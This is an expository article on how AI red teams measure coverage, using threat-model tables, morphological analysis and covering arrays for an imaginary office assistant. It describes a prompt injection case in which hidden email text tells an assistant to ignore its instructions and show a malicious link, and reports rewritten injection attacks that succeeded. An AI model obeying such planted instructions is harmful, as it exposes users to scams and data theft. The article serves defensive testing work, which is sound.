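# Coverage guarantees in red-teaming and threat-model enumeration

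## What does a red team mean by coverage?

Red-teaming means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses before a real adversary does. In artificial intelligence, the target is usually a language model (a program that writes text in reply to text) or a product built on one. The red team tries to make it leak data, take unauthorised actions or write harmful material. Nobody can try every attack, so every team tests a selection. Some teams try whatever their members think of. Others describe the threats in a table, with one row for who attacks, another for the route the attack takes and so on, and use rules to choose combinations from it. Some of these rules come from morphological analysis, which lists the options in each row and removes combinations that make no sense. Others come from combinatorial testing, a branch of software testing that fits many combinations into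 few tests. A table also lets a team measure how much it has tested. In a coverage claim, the team states what share of a named set it has tested, by what method and with what result.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name "red team" to Kriegsspiel, a war game the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. The US National Security Agency brought the idea into computer security in the 1980s, with independent evaluators playing the attacker against classified systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as a "structured testing effort" to find weak points in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the developers' help. The *Glossary of Terms* from NTIA, the US telecommunications agency,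 adds that dedicated teams using adversarial methods do most of this work, and that the flaws they look for include discriminatory outputs and unforeseen behaviour.

Neither definition specifies how much a team must try before it can stop. Majumdar and colleagues report that the field has no consensus on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of AI red-teaming. According to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), automation has made the term even less clear, because a program that sends thousands of prepared attacks to a model looks a lot like a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases with a common score. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats red-teaming as one phase of a broader testing process and warns regulators against using the word for all of it.

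Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) write in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* that AI red-teaming "lacks a coherent theoretical foundation", but that existing practice points to one primary objective, a comprehensive view of a system's entire "harm surface", often called coverage. A team that wants to cover the entire harm surface needs an account of what that surface includes, which the missing theory would have to supply.

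Coverage can mean the range of attackers or the range of aims they pursue, and one of the exercises that Kennedy and colleagues describe shows the difference. In autumn 2024 organisers enrolled 457 US residents, with almost no entry requirements, to attack three language models, partly to answer the complaint that in-house teams are too uniform to achieve coverage. The participants worked on three scenarios: getting a meal planner to give harmful advice, getting a travel adviser to make mistakes, and getting a film and television guide to reveal spoilers. The exercise had a wide range of attackers but a narrow range of aims, so whether its coverage was good depends on which of the two one counts.

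### A threat model as a table

A threat model describes who might cause harm, by what means, against what, and under which assumptions. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) sets out the template that Microsoft's AI red team uses. Its parts are the system under test, the actor whom the team imitates, the tactics and techniques, the weakness that lets the attack work, and the impact. The actor can be an attacker or an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident. The paper's example is a prompt injection attack on an assistant that summarises a user's email. A scammer sends a message with hidden text that tells the assistant to ignore its earlier instructions and show a malicious link. The weakness is that language models struggle to tell instructions from data. The impact depends on the link, which might install malware if the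 user clicks it.

A description like this becomes countable once someone divides it into parameters and values. A parameter is one dimension of the threat model, such as the entry point of an attack, and a value is one of the options listed for it, such as "email". A configuration is a choice of one value for each parameter, which gives one abstract threat scenario.

An imaginary office assistant reads a company's email and shared documents, uses tools such as web search, and answers staff in a chat window. Its red team chooses five parameters.

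| Parameter | Values | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | user, outsider, insider | 3 |
| Entry point | chat, email, shared document, tool output | 4 |
| Aim | steal data, unauthorised action, harmful content | 3 |
| Language | English, another major language, a language with little training data | 3 |
| Length | single turn, many turns | 2 |

The user is the person who gives the assistant its instructions, an insider is anyone else in the company, and an outsider is anyone outside it. "Outsider, email, steal data, English, single turn" is one configuration, close to the scammer's attack above. If every combination is possible, the table's 15 values give 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 216 configurations. A constraint, a rule that some combination cannot occur, would lower that number.

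A team can also count smaller pieces. "Email" with "steal data" is a pair of values, which leaves the attacker, the language and the length open. To count the pairs, take each pair of parameters and multiply their numbers of values:

| | Entry point (4) | Aim (3) | Language (3) | Length (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker (3) | 12 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Entry point (4) | | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| Aim (3) | | | 9 | 6 |
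| Language (3) | | | | 6 |

The rows add up to 36, 32, 15 and 6, for a total of 89 pairs. The same procedure with three parameters at a time gives 261 triples, including 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 from attacker, entry point and aim. In general, a t-way combination is a choice of values for t of the parameters, with the others left open, so pairs are 2-way combinations and triples are 3-way.

There are fewer pairs than configurations because many configurations share the same pair. For example, "email" with "steal data" occurs in 18 of the 216 configurations (three attackers × three languages × two lengths). Each test covers ten pairs, one for each pairing of the five parameters. Covering arrays, which are sets of tests that include every t-way combination at least once, take advantage of this overlap.

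### A share of what?

Suppose the red team has time for four tests and wants to try everything on the list.

| Test | Attacker | Entry point | Aim | Language | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | outsider | email | steal data | English | single turn |
| 2 | user | chat | harmful content | another major language | single turn |
| 3 | outsider | tool output | unauthorised action | another major language | many turns |
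| 4 | insider | shared document | steal data | little training data | many turns |

The four tests include all 15 values. Software testers call this strategy "all values" or "each choice". *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications* (Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues) notes that it needs at least as many tests as there are values in the longest list. The longest list here is the four entry points, so the team needs at least four tests. It could truthfully report that it had tested every attacker, every entry point, every aim, every language and both lengths. Yet four tests with ten pairs each can cover at most 40 of the 89 pairs. These four do cover 40, because no two of them share more than one value, and they leave 49 untested. For example, email appears only in a single-turn English test with an outsider who wants to steal data, so no test uses email to try to trigger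 an unauthorised action or includes an email in a language with little training data.

One formula gives all the percentages that the team might quote. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines the t-way coverage of a set of data D as

CCᵗ(D) = |Dᵗ| / |Uᵗ|

where |Dᵗ| is the number of t-way combinations that appear in D and |Uᵗ| is the number of valid ones. With t = 1 the formula counts values, and with t equal to the number of parameters it counts whole configurations. For the four tests it gives:

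| Share of | t | Covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed values | 1 | 15 of 15 | 100% |
| Pairs | 2 | 40 of 89 | 45% |
| Triples | 3 | 40 of 261 | 15% |
| Configurations | 5 | 4 of 216 | 1.9% |

Kuhn and colleagues distinguish two measures of pair coverage. Figures like the 45% are total coverage. Simple coverage is stricter, because it counts a pair of parameters only if the tests include every one of its value pairs. In their small example, four tests of four yes-or-no parameters have a total pair coverage of 79% and a simple pair coverage of 33%. The office assistant's four tests have zero simple coverage, because even the smallest pairs of parameters, such as language and length, have six value pairs and so need six tests.

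Published benchmarks have gaps of this kind too. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes prompt injection along nine dimensions with two categories each, such as whether the planted instruction is visible to the user and whether it takes effect only after some condition is met. This gives 512 configurations and 144 pairs of categories from different dimensions. Nine benchmarks taken together broadly covered the single categories, but 19 of the 144 pairs (13.2%) appeared in none of them. Fifteen of the missing pairs were among the 36 that combine two of the rarer categories.

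Adding more tests does not necessarily increase coverage, so coverage has to be counted directly. One of the nine benchmarks holds 208,095 distinct attack samples, collected in a public competition against an email assistant, but all of them belong to four attack scenarios. Similarly, the office assistant's team could write ten thousand prompts for its four configurations and still cover only 40 of the 89 pairs. Tests that were not designed around combinations can also cover many of them. Kuhn and colleagues report that more than 7,000 existing tests for a spacecraft system, written using engineering judgment, included every value pair for 82% of the pairs of variables.

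The choice of denominator can greatly change a coverage figure. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) sorted attacks on language models into a table of 24 cells, four targets by six techniques, and found that three well-known benchmarks cover at most 6 of them, or 25%. If each cell is weighted by the number of attack types listed in it, the same benchmarks score about 80%, because they test the cells where researchers have published most. Iyer and colleagues prefer the lower figure because the higher one confuses research attention with the importance of a threat. That seems right, though weighting all cells equally is also a judgment about importance. Both figures count a cell as covered once a benchmark tests at least one method in it, even though the largest cell holds 125 attack types.

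This dispute rests on a fourth possible meaning of a coverage percentage. Besides a share of values, t-way combinations or configurations, it could be a share of the probability of real attacks. An owner who hears "90% covered" will probably take it to mean that nine in ten future attacks will resemble something the team tried. Counting cells can't support that reading. If most real attackers of the office assistant wrote English emails, a handful of configurations would carry more of the risk than all the rest, and a team could cover most of the table while missing most of the danger, or the reverse. The table lists what can happen but not how often, so that information must come from another source.

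### Tested, and tested and safe

The percentages so far measure testing effort, so they would be the same whether the assistant resisted every attack or fell for every one. Some papers use "coverage" for results instead. For example, *AutoPI* (2026), which presents an automated red team for prompt injection, reports the fraction of listed attack techniques that produced at least one successful injection. If the office assistant withstood all four tests, its value coverage would be 100% by the testers' definition, but its coverage measured as in *AutoPI* would be 0%. A reader who doesn't know which definition is being used could mistake a good result for a bad one.

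There is also no settled number of attempts that makes a configuration "tested". In software testing, one is enough. NIST's glossary entry *Variable value configuration coverage* counts a combination as covered if at least one test case includes it. That convention suits a program that responds to the same input the same way each time. But a language model may refuse a request nine times and comply the tenth, which is one reason Bullwinkel and colleagues value testing at scale. When they probed an image generator for gender bias, they sent it each prompt 50 times. A configuration also includes many possible prompts, since countless different emails fit "outsider, email, steal data, English, single turn".

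A team that calls a system "tested and safe" needs to say how often an attack would have to work for the claim to cover it. Suppose the team makes 20 independent attempts in one configuration and all of them fail. If such attacks worked one time in five, 20 straight failures would have a probability of about 1%, so the team can nearly rule out that rate. If they worked one time in a hundred, the same result would have a probability of about 82%, and the team has learned almost nothing about whether the weakness exists. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), above a calculable rate of harm, a benchmark of modest size can certify a category to a stated standard of evidence, and a clean result then outweighs a single reproduced failure. Below that rate, no fixed benchmark of feasible size provides the evidence, at least when the scoring rule stays fixed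 and the trials are roughly independent.

A clean result in one part of a table also does not carry over to the next. Chang and colleagues took 40 attacks from an existing benchmark and tested them against a recent OpenAI model with no added defence. None succeeded. They then had another model rewrite each attack so that it stayed on the topic of the user's task, acted only under a stated condition, and altered the content of the assistant's work without changing which tools it used. Seven of the 40 rewritten attacks succeeded. The sample is small, but the target model and the underlying scenarios were the same in both tests.

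*The International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cautions that finding no risks does not imply that the risks are low, because bugs often escape detection, especially when a red team has little access or few resources. It adds that the team's make-up, its instructions and the number of attack rounds can all change which risks the exercise covers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls red-teaming a pillar of AI risk assessment but notes that red teams sometimes miss vulnerabilities.

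A team can guarantee outright only facts about its table. Anyone with the list of tests can check that every pair of values appears, and no future attack can make that false. A guarantee about the world would also require that the prompts fairly represent their configurations, that the assistant will behave in use as it did under test, and that the table contains the threats that matter. The last of these is the hardest to secure. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) presents a tool with more than 45 attack strategies, with the caveat that "no fixed catalog can claim complete coverage", since new kinds of attack keep appearing. Chang and colleagues likewise do not claim that their nine dimensions are exhaustive, and they say that the medium of the attack (text, image or audio) may need adding. The office assistant's table also omits the medium, so its red team could run all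 216 configurations in plain text and report 100% on every line of the count without testing whether the assistant follows instructions written in a picture.

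## How does morphological analysis turn a threat into a table of scenarios?

Fritz Zwicky, a Swiss astrophysicist at the California Institute of Technology, developed morphological analysis in the 1930s and 1940s. Biologists and linguists already used "morphology" to mean the study of form in plants or words, and Zwicky wanted to study the structure of ideas and problems in the same way. *Strategic Decision Support using Computerised Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey, 2004) reports that he applied the method to classifying objects in the sky, to jet and rocket engines, and to the law of space travel.

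In the early 1990s, Tom Ritchey and his colleagues at the Swedish Defence Research Agency wanted a way to model problems that can't be usefully quantified. Ritchey (2009) recounts in *Developing Scenario Laboratories with Computer-Aided Morphological Analysis* that they began by extending the typologies of social science and thought their method was new until they learned that Zwicky had developed it in the 1940s. Zwicky had worked by hand, but the agency added software in 1995. By 2009 about 80 projects had used it, more than 40 of them for Swedish defence authorities.

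### From a question to a table

A group of experts states a question as exactly as it can, picks the parameters that matter most to the answer, and lists the values each parameter can take. The Norwegian defence researcher Iver Johansen, in *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis*, suggests beginning with the extremes. For the actors who might threaten Norway, he took a state as the largest and a single person as the smallest, then put "network" and "business enterprise" between them. The values of each parameter should cover every possibility and overlap as little as possible.

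A group can make any parameter's list of values exhaustive by adding "none of the above". Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, requires this whenever a value of one parameter is compatible with nothing on another parameter's list. The office assistant's team could add "some other route" to its list of entry points. The list would then be exhaustive, but nobody could write a test for the new value until someone thought of a specific route.

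The next step is the cross-consistency assessment. The group checks whether each pair of values from different parameters can occur together, regardless of whether one causes the other. If a pair can't, the group removes every configuration that contains it. Ritchey and Johansen call the remaining configurations the solution space.

Suppose the office assistant's team asks whether an outsider can attack through the chat window. A thief who logs in with a stolen password is outside the company but also gives the assistant its instructions, so he fits both "outsider" and "user", and the team has to tighten its definitions. If it decides that whoever types in the chat counts as the user, then "chat" can't be paired with "outsider" or "insider". Ruling out those 2 of the 89 pairs would remove 36 of the 216 configurations.

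### Why judge pairs?

Checking pairs takes much less work than checking configurations. A new parameter multiplies the number of configurations by its number of values, but it adds only that number times the number of values already in the table to the count of pairs. For example, if the office assistant's team added the medium of the attack (text, image or audio), the configurations would increase from 216 to 648, but the pairs would increase only from 89 to 134, because each of the three new values needs checking against the 15 old ones.

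If each of N parameters has v values, there are v^N configurations and v² × N(N − 1)/2 pairs. The number of configurations therefore grows exponentially with the number of parameters, and the number of pairs only quadratically. Ritchey's figures for parameters with four values each show how fast the two separate:

| Parameters | Pairs | Configurations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48 | 64 |
| 5 | 160 | 1,024 |
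| 7 | 336 | 16,384 |
| 9 | 576 | 262,144 |

Ritchey's *General Morphological Analysis* (2022) gives the example of a table with seven parameters of six values each, which make 279,936 configurations. The same table has 756 pairs of values. At a minute per judgment, a group could check the pairs in under 13 hours, while the configurations would take more than two years of full-time work. Some pairs will need much more than a minute, but the group can often skip others. For instance, an attack's language doesn't limit its length, so the office assistant's team could skip all six pairs of values for those two parameters.

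Ritchey recommends looking for such unconnected parameters, both to save time and to avoid constraining the same relationship twice. If two parameters limit each other only through a third and the group also adds a direct rule between them, it may remove configurations that could occur. Checking only pairs can also leave impossible configurations in the table, because three values may be compatible in pairs but impossible together.

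### What counts as inconsistent?

Ritchey distinguishes logical, empirical and normative reasons for ruling out a pair of options. A logical contradiction follows from the meaning of the words alone. For example, in a study of Swedish bomb shelters, the option of building only in the largest cities contradicted the option of giving everyone the same quality of shelter.

Empirical inconsistencies depend on what people know about the world. A disaster-planning study in Kobe, Japan, listed types of hazard and ways of reducing risk, one of which was to prevent the hazard. That option is inconsistent with earthquakes because nobody can prevent them. Ritchey qualifies this with "yet", and a group that rules out a pair on these grounds may have to restore it when technology changes.

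A normative constraint removes a pair that could occur but that the group thinks should not. When Ritchey's team modelled how well Swedish rescue services were prepared for chemical accidents, the fire chiefs ruled out having specialised equipment without the training to use it, even though this was possible and similar mismatches had already caused trouble.

Ritchey accepts normative constraints but wants groups to use them with great care and label them clearly. He worries that people will pass off ideology as evidence, or hide a legitimate ethical concern behind an argument that looks logical or factual. Normative constraints cause a further problem in a table of threats because attackers don't share the group's norms. If the office assistant's team ruled out "user" with "steal data" because employees ought to be trustworthy, it would lose 24 configurations that a dishonest employee could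 still carry out. Normative constraints make more sense in a table of the defender's own options. Ritchey often builds one table for events outside the defender's control and another for the defender's choices, then links them. A team could therefore confine its normative judgments to the second table.

Empirical constraints carry a less obvious risk because they can exclude attacks that everyone else considers far-fetched but that a red team may care about most. Ritchey and Johansen both allow a group to rule out highly improbable pairs as well as impossible ones. This conflicts with Johansen's statement that a scenario should be included because it might happen, not because of its probability. Zwicky marked each pair as either possible or impossible, but Ritchey adds an intermediate mark for pairs that are unlikely or far-fetched without being impossible. To avoid the conflict, a red team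 could keep all of those pairs and remove only the ones it believes cannot occur.

### A lone insider at a nuclear plant

Once the group has removed the inconsistent configurations, it can query the ones that remain. It fixes the values it is interested in, and the software shows which values of the other parameters are compatible with them. Any parameter can be the starting point, so a planner can begin with a type of attacker and look for possible aims, or do the reverse.

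Ritchey describes a model of this kind that his agency built for the Swedish Nuclear Power Inspectorate to generate terrorist threat scenarios. The table had over one million formal configurations, and the cross-consistency assessment reduced them to 2,154. When the analysts fixed the attacker as a lone insider and the aim as stopping operations, 24 scenarios remained, few enough for a group of experts to read and discuss in a day.

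The inspectorate's table kept about 0.2% of its configurations. Ritchey says most tables keep between 1% and 10%. According to him, a very low share can reflect the nature of the problem, but it can also come from a group's habit of finding conflicts between parameters that have no direct connection. Nobody can tell which happened from the share alone, so the large reduction isn't evidence that the right scenarios survived. If the group was too strict, the missing scenarios include workable plans for sabotage, and no query of the model will return them.

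### Exhaustive relative to what?

Johansen makes a stronger claim for the method. In a study for Norway's Chief of Defence, his group of experts wanted a set of scenario classes that would together cover every external challenge to the country's security. The group chose four parameters: the actor (4 values), the goal (4), the method (8) and the means (6). These give 768 configurations and 176 pairs of values. The group judged about two-thirds of the pairs inconsistent, which left only 12 configurations. Johansen then merged similar ones into six classes.

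| Scenario class | Configurations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic attack | 1 | A state seizes part of Norway with large-scale military force |
| Limited attack | 3 | A state attacks infrastructure with limited military force |
| Coercive diplomacy | 2 | A state uses economic sanctions to win concessions |
| Terrorist attack | 3 | A network attacks the population |
| Criminality | 2 | A business breaks the law for profit |
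| Military peacetime operations | 1 | A state's forces gather intelligence |

Johansen writes that this classification ensures that "every generic security challenge is represented". Anyone can check that the six classes contain all 12 surviving configurations, but whether they contain every challenge to Norway depends on the lists and the 176 judgments.

The list of goals is incomplete. Its entries are regime change, political concessions, military exercises or intelligence, and economic gain, and a bomber who wants revenge and has no demands fits none of them. The list of means is at least nominally complete because it ends with "other means", but the list of goals has no such entry.

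One of the group's important judgments was that no state could take military control of all of Norway. It considered Russia the only candidate, and thought Russia would need so long to build up its forces that Norway and NATO could organise a defence. Johansen assumes that an enemy would need control of the whole country to overthrow its government, so this judgment also removed regime change, the most extreme goal on the list, from the solution space. The most severe scenario in the table therefore depended on an assessment of one country's forces at one time, though that assessment may have been reasonable then.

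The 12 configurations also omit a less obvious case, in which a state uses civilians to sabotage infrastructure and extract political concessions. The table can describe this case, because Johansen defines non-military force as force used by people outside any recognised armed forces, which would include civilian intelligence officers or hired hackers. The 12 do include the same attack by a network or an individual. Every pair of values in the omitted configuration appears somewhere in the 12 except "state" with "limited non-military force", so the group must have judged those two inconsistent. Johansen does say that another state might support terrorists, which would place the sabotage under "terrorist attack". But a planner who searched the solution space for everything a hostile state might do would still not find it.

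Johansen recommends testing how the outcome changes when the group changes its judgments. He concedes that nobody can rule out unidentified scenarios outside the table, just as any scientific result stays open to new evidence. His classes are therefore exhaustive only relative to four parameters, 22 values and one group's opinion of which pairs of values can occur.

### A language model as adviser

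Much of a cross-consistency assessment is arguing about pairs, and language models can produce arguments quickly. In *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024) tried using them this way to develop scenarios for human technology a thousand years from now. The scenarios were meant to help astronomers decide what signs of technology to look for on other planets.

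Their first table had three parameters: the economy (scarcity or non-scarcity), political rule (by one, few, all or none) and society (hierarchical or distributed). This gave 16 configurations and 20 pairs of values. They asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, for a first assessment of whether each pair was consistent, with short arguments for and against. The researchers then reviewed and corrected the answers and made the final decisions. They report that using the model saved significant time but that some of its assessments were wrong.

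They scored each pair from 0 (no consistency) to 3 (high consistency) and rejected those below 2. They rejected eight of the 20 pairs, including rule by one person in a society without hierarchy. Three scenarios remained. None included the value "rule by none", because every configuration with that value contained at least one rejected pair.

A second table described the technology itself, with five parameters, 360 configurations and 113 pairs. This time the researchers kept only pairs that scored 3, which removed 50 pairs and left 11 configurations. A pair that scored 2 therefore counted as consistent in the first table but inconsistent in the second. That may be acceptable for picking a few illustrative futures, but in a threat table the stricter cut-off would remove attacks that the group itself considered moderately plausible.

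| Table | Configurations | Kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish nuclear study | over 1,000,000 | 2,154 | about 0.2% |
| Norwegian defence | 768 | 12 | 1.6% |
| Technosphere, society | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| Technosphere, technology | 360 | 11 | 3.1% |

The study supports using a model to prepare the discussion, with people checking every pair, but gives little support for letting the model decide. Reviewers might also accept a fluent argument too easily if they read it before thinking about the pair themselves. A team could guard against this by having its members score the pairs before reading the model's arguments.

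### An audit trail for judgment

Ritchey favors the method mainly because it leaves an audit trail. When experts invent scenarios in conversation, nobody can later reconstruct why they included one and left out another. In a morphological analysis, each missing configuration contains at least one pair that the group rejected, and Ritchey insists that the group write down its reasons during the assessment, before it forgets them. For example, Johansen published the surviving configurations and explained the judgment about Russia, so a reader can notice that the table lacks a state saboteur and can reconsider regime change if Russia's forces change.

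The other advantage is what Ritchey calls "garbage detection". A vague parameter can go unnoticed until someone has to judge whether each of its values can occur with each value of another parameter. The thief with the stolen password is a small example. Ritchey says the first assessment usually exposes concepts that are too vague, too detailed or too coarse, and that the group may have to redo whole parameters, which he treats as part of the design process. For instance, if two neighbouring values get the same judgments throughout the table, the group can merge them.

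These checks improve the definitions already in the table. They do much less to reveal a parameter nobody has proposed, and a group can agree on clear definitions while sharing a mistaken belief about what attackers can do. Ritchey acknowledges that the output of an analysis is no better than its input. The results also depend heavily on who takes part. He recommends an impartial outside facilitator and keeps senior managers out of the sessions because they tend to dominate them.

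Giving two groups the same question and comparing their tables could show how much a table depends on who builds it. None of Ritchey's four papers reports such a comparison, and neither does Johansen's. An audit trail can't replace the comparison, because a record of how one group reached its table doesn't show that another group would have reached the same one.

The comparison would be hardest at the start, since two groups might choose different parameters and have no pairs in common. It would be easier to give both groups a finished table and have them judge the pairs separately. Even then, a high rate of agreement could be misleading, because each rejected pair in the office assistant's table removes between 18 and 36 of the 216 configurations. Two groups could agree on 85 of the 89 pairs (96%) and still disagree about whether as many as 144 configurations are possible.

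## How can a few tests cover every pair of values?

A morphological analysis can leave more configurations than a team has time to test. The Swedish nuclear table still had 2,154, and the office assistant has 216 if its team rules none out. Combinatorial testing starts from the same kind of table, but the team runs only enough configurations for every pair of values, or every triple, to appear in at least one test.

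Mathematicians call such a set of tests a covering array. *Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays* (Colbourn, 2004) defines it as a grid with one row per test and one column per parameter. The grid has strength t if, for any t columns, every combination of those parameters' values appears in at least one row. The office assistant's four earlier tests have strength 1, and covering every pair requires strength 2.

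Covering arrays are a looser form of an older design, the orthogonal array, in which every combination must appear equally often. In a covering array, some combinations can appear more often than others. Lei (2005) points out in *In-Parameter-Order* that orthogonal arrays don't always exist and that they need every parameter to have the same number of values. The office assistant's parameters have between two and four values, so its team needs a covering array.

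### Twelve tests for 89 pairs

The following 12 tests form a covering array of strength 2 for the office assistant. Each test's code gives its five values in order, with T for tool output, 1 to 3 for the languages, s for a single turn, and m for many turns.

| Test | Code | Attacker | Entry point | Aim | Language | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | UCS1m | user | chat | steal data | English | many turns |
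| 2 | OCA2m | outsider | chat | unauthorised action | another major language | many turns |
| 3 | ICH3s | insider | chat | harmful content | little training data | single turn |
| 4 | UEA3s | user | email | unauthorised action | little training data | single turn |
| 5 | OEH1m | outsider | email | harmful content | English | many turns |
| 6 | IES2s | insider | email | steal data | another major language | single turn |
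| 7 | UDH2s | user | shared document | harmful content | another major language | single turn |
| 8 | ODS3s | outsider | shared document | steal data | little training data | single turn |
| 9 | IDA1m | insider | shared document | unauthorised action | English | many turns |
| 10 | UTS1s | user | tool output | steal data | English | single turn |
| 11 | OTA2s | outsider | tool output | unauthorised action | another major language | single turn |
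| 12 | ITH3m | insider | tool output | harmful content | little training data | many turns |

A reader can check the array by hand. Each entry point appears in three tests and is paired once with every attacker, aim and language, which accounts for 36 pairs. The first nine tests contain every pairing of attacker with aim, attacker with language, and aim with language, which adds 27. Each of the 13 values other than the two lengths appears in at least one single-turn test and at least one test with many turns, which adds 26 and brings the total to 89.

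Twelve tests can cover all 89 pairs because each test covers ten, which makes 120 pairs in total, counting repeats. Exactly 63 pairs appear once, and the other 26 appear two or three times.

The array also covers some larger combinations. Each test contains ten triples, and only three triples appear twice. For example, tests 1 and 10 both have a user trying to steal data in English. The 12 tests therefore cover 117 different triples.

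| Share of | Four earlier tests | The 12-test array |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 40 of 89 (45%) | 89 of 89 (100%) |
| Triples | 40 of 261 (15%) | 117 of 261 (45%) |
| Configurations | 4 of 216 (1.9%) | 12 of 216 (6%) |

### Why the team can't use fewer

Covering all 89 pairs takes at least 12 tests. The four entry points and three attackers make 12 pairs, and each test covers only one of these because it has one entry point and one attacker. Colbourn gives the general rule that an array of strength t needs at least as many tests as the product of the t largest numbers of values. For the office assistant's table, this minimum is 4 × 3 = 12 for pairs and 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 for triples.

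An array that reaches this lower bound is as small as possible, but some tables have no such array. For example, an online introduction by NIST notes that with four yes-or-no parameters, the bound for pairs is 2 × 2 = 4, but the smallest array has five tests. According to NIST, the smallest possible size is generally unknown except for pairs of yes-or-no parameters.

The bound doesn't depend on the number of parameters. If the office assistant's team added a three-value parameter for the attack's medium, the bound for pairs would stay at 12, though a real array might need a few more tests. A new parameter adds pairs to cover, but each test also covers more pairs. Kuhn and colleagues show that if every parameter has v values, one test covers 1/vᵗ of all t-way combinations, however many parameters there are. With yes-or-no parameters, one test covers a quarter of the pairs.

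In practice the number of parameters matters a little, because later tests repeat some pairs from earlier ones. If the parameters are yes-or-no, a random test has a one-in-four chance of including any particular missing pair. On average it therefore includes a quarter of the missing pairs, and some test must include at least that many. A team that always finds such a test removes at least a quarter of the missing pairs each time. Doubling the number of parameters roughly quadruples the number of pairs, but five extra tests nearly make up for this, since 0.75⁵ is about 0.24. Each further doubling adds about five tests at most, so the size of the array grows with the logarithm of the number of parameters.

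The smallest arrays do much better than this argument guarantees. For an even number N of tests, the largest number of yes-or-no parameters for which they can cover every pair of values is the number of ways to choose N/2 things from N − 1. Colbourn credits this result to Kleitman and Spencer and, independently, to Katona. Ten tests can therefore cover every pair of values among 126 parameters, and 20 tests can do so for 92,378.

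### How a greedy generator builds an array

Lei notes that finding the smallest array for pairs is an NP-complete problem, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast for every large table. Software therefore looks for a small array that may not be the smallest. NIST distributes a free generator called ACTS, and NIST's *Combinatorial testing* page names IPOG as the algorithm for constructing arrays. Lei, Kacker and colleagues (2007), in *IPOG*, describe it as a greedy method, one that takes whatever looks best at each step without planning ahead. It works as follows:

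1. Put the parameters in any order and write one test for every combination of values of the first t parameters.
2. Take the next parameter and list every t-way combination that includes one of its values and otherwise uses only parameters already in the tests.
3. Go through the existing tests in turn. Give each one the value of the new parameter that covers the most combinations still on the list, and cross those off.
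4. If any combinations remain, fit them into blank places in existing tests, or add new tests for them. Leave blank any value that doesn't matter.
5. Repeat from step 2 until every parameter is in the tests.

To cover every pair of values in the office assistant's table, the generator could start by combining each attacker with each entry point, which gives 12 tests. The next parameter, aim, adds 21 pairs to cover: nine with attackers and 12 with entry points. The generator assigns "steal data" to the first test, a user in the chat, which covers two of these pairs. It assigns "unauthorised action" to the second, an outsider in the chat, because "steal data" is already paired with "chat" and would cover only one new pair.

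For the fifth test, an outsider using email, "steal data" and "harmful content" tie because each would cover two new pairs. If the generator breaks ties by taking the first value on the list, it picks "steal data". After it has given all 12 tests an aim, the pair "email" with "harmful content" is still missing, so it has to add a 13th test. If it had picked "harmful content", the 12 tests would have covered all 21 pairs, with the same aims as in the array above. It could then also have added language and length without another test, although its greedy choices of length differ from those in the printed array. IPOG never removes a test, so one bad choice in a tie can leave an array larger than necessary.

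Kacker, Kuhn and Lei (2015) reduced some of this waste in *Improving IPOG’s Vertical Growth Based on a Graph Coloring Scheme*. The original algorithm covers the leftover combinations in step 4 in an arbitrary order. Their revised version chooses the order more carefully, and it needed fewer tests for many real systems.

Even the original version could come very close to the minimum number of tests. Lei and colleagues tried it on part of an aircraft collision avoidance system with 12 parameters and 460,800 configurations. Two of the parameters have ten values, one has four, two have three and seven have two. Multiplying the largest of these numbers gives the lower bounds on the number of tests.

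| Strength | Lower bound | Tests generated with IPOG |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 400 | 400 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 1,361 |
| 5 | 3,600 | 4,219 |
| 6 | 7,200 | 10,919 |

The arrays for pairs and triples are therefore as small as possible. Four other generators needed between 413 and 9,158 tests to cover the same triples, so the number of tests can depend heavily on the choice of tool.

An older method called AETG builds one complete test at a time. For each test, it generates a number of candidates (Lei mentions a suggested 50), each with the parameters in a random order, and keeps the one that includes the most pairs not yet covered. Two runs on the same table can therefore give different arrays. IPOG always gives the same array, so anyone with the table, its order and the same version of the tool can reproduce the tests, which is useful for a red team that wants outsiders to check its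 work.

### What larger tables cost

The savings grow quickly with the size of the table. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, describe a control panel with 34 on-off switches and about 17 billion possible settings. A single test contains 5,984 3-way combinations, so only 33 tests are needed to cover every 3-way combination and 85 to cover every 4-way combination.

In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) consider a harder case, a device with 20 inputs that can each take ten values, giving 10²⁰ configurations. There are 4,845 ways to choose four inputs, and each choice allows 10⁴ combinations of values, which makes 48,450,000 4-way combinations. Each test covers 4,845 of these, so covering them all takes at least 10,000 tests. Overlap between tests raises the number, and they estimate that about 20,000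 tests may be enough.

That estimate looks optimistic for a greedy generator. Lei and colleagues needed 28,985 tests to cover the 4-way combinations of only ten parameters with ten values each, and an array for 20 such parameters also has to cover the 4-way combinations of any ten of them. But even 100,000 tests would be a tiny fraction of the 10²⁰ possible combinations. The harder problem for a red team is running and judging tens of thousands of attacks, which is realistic only if a program does most of both.

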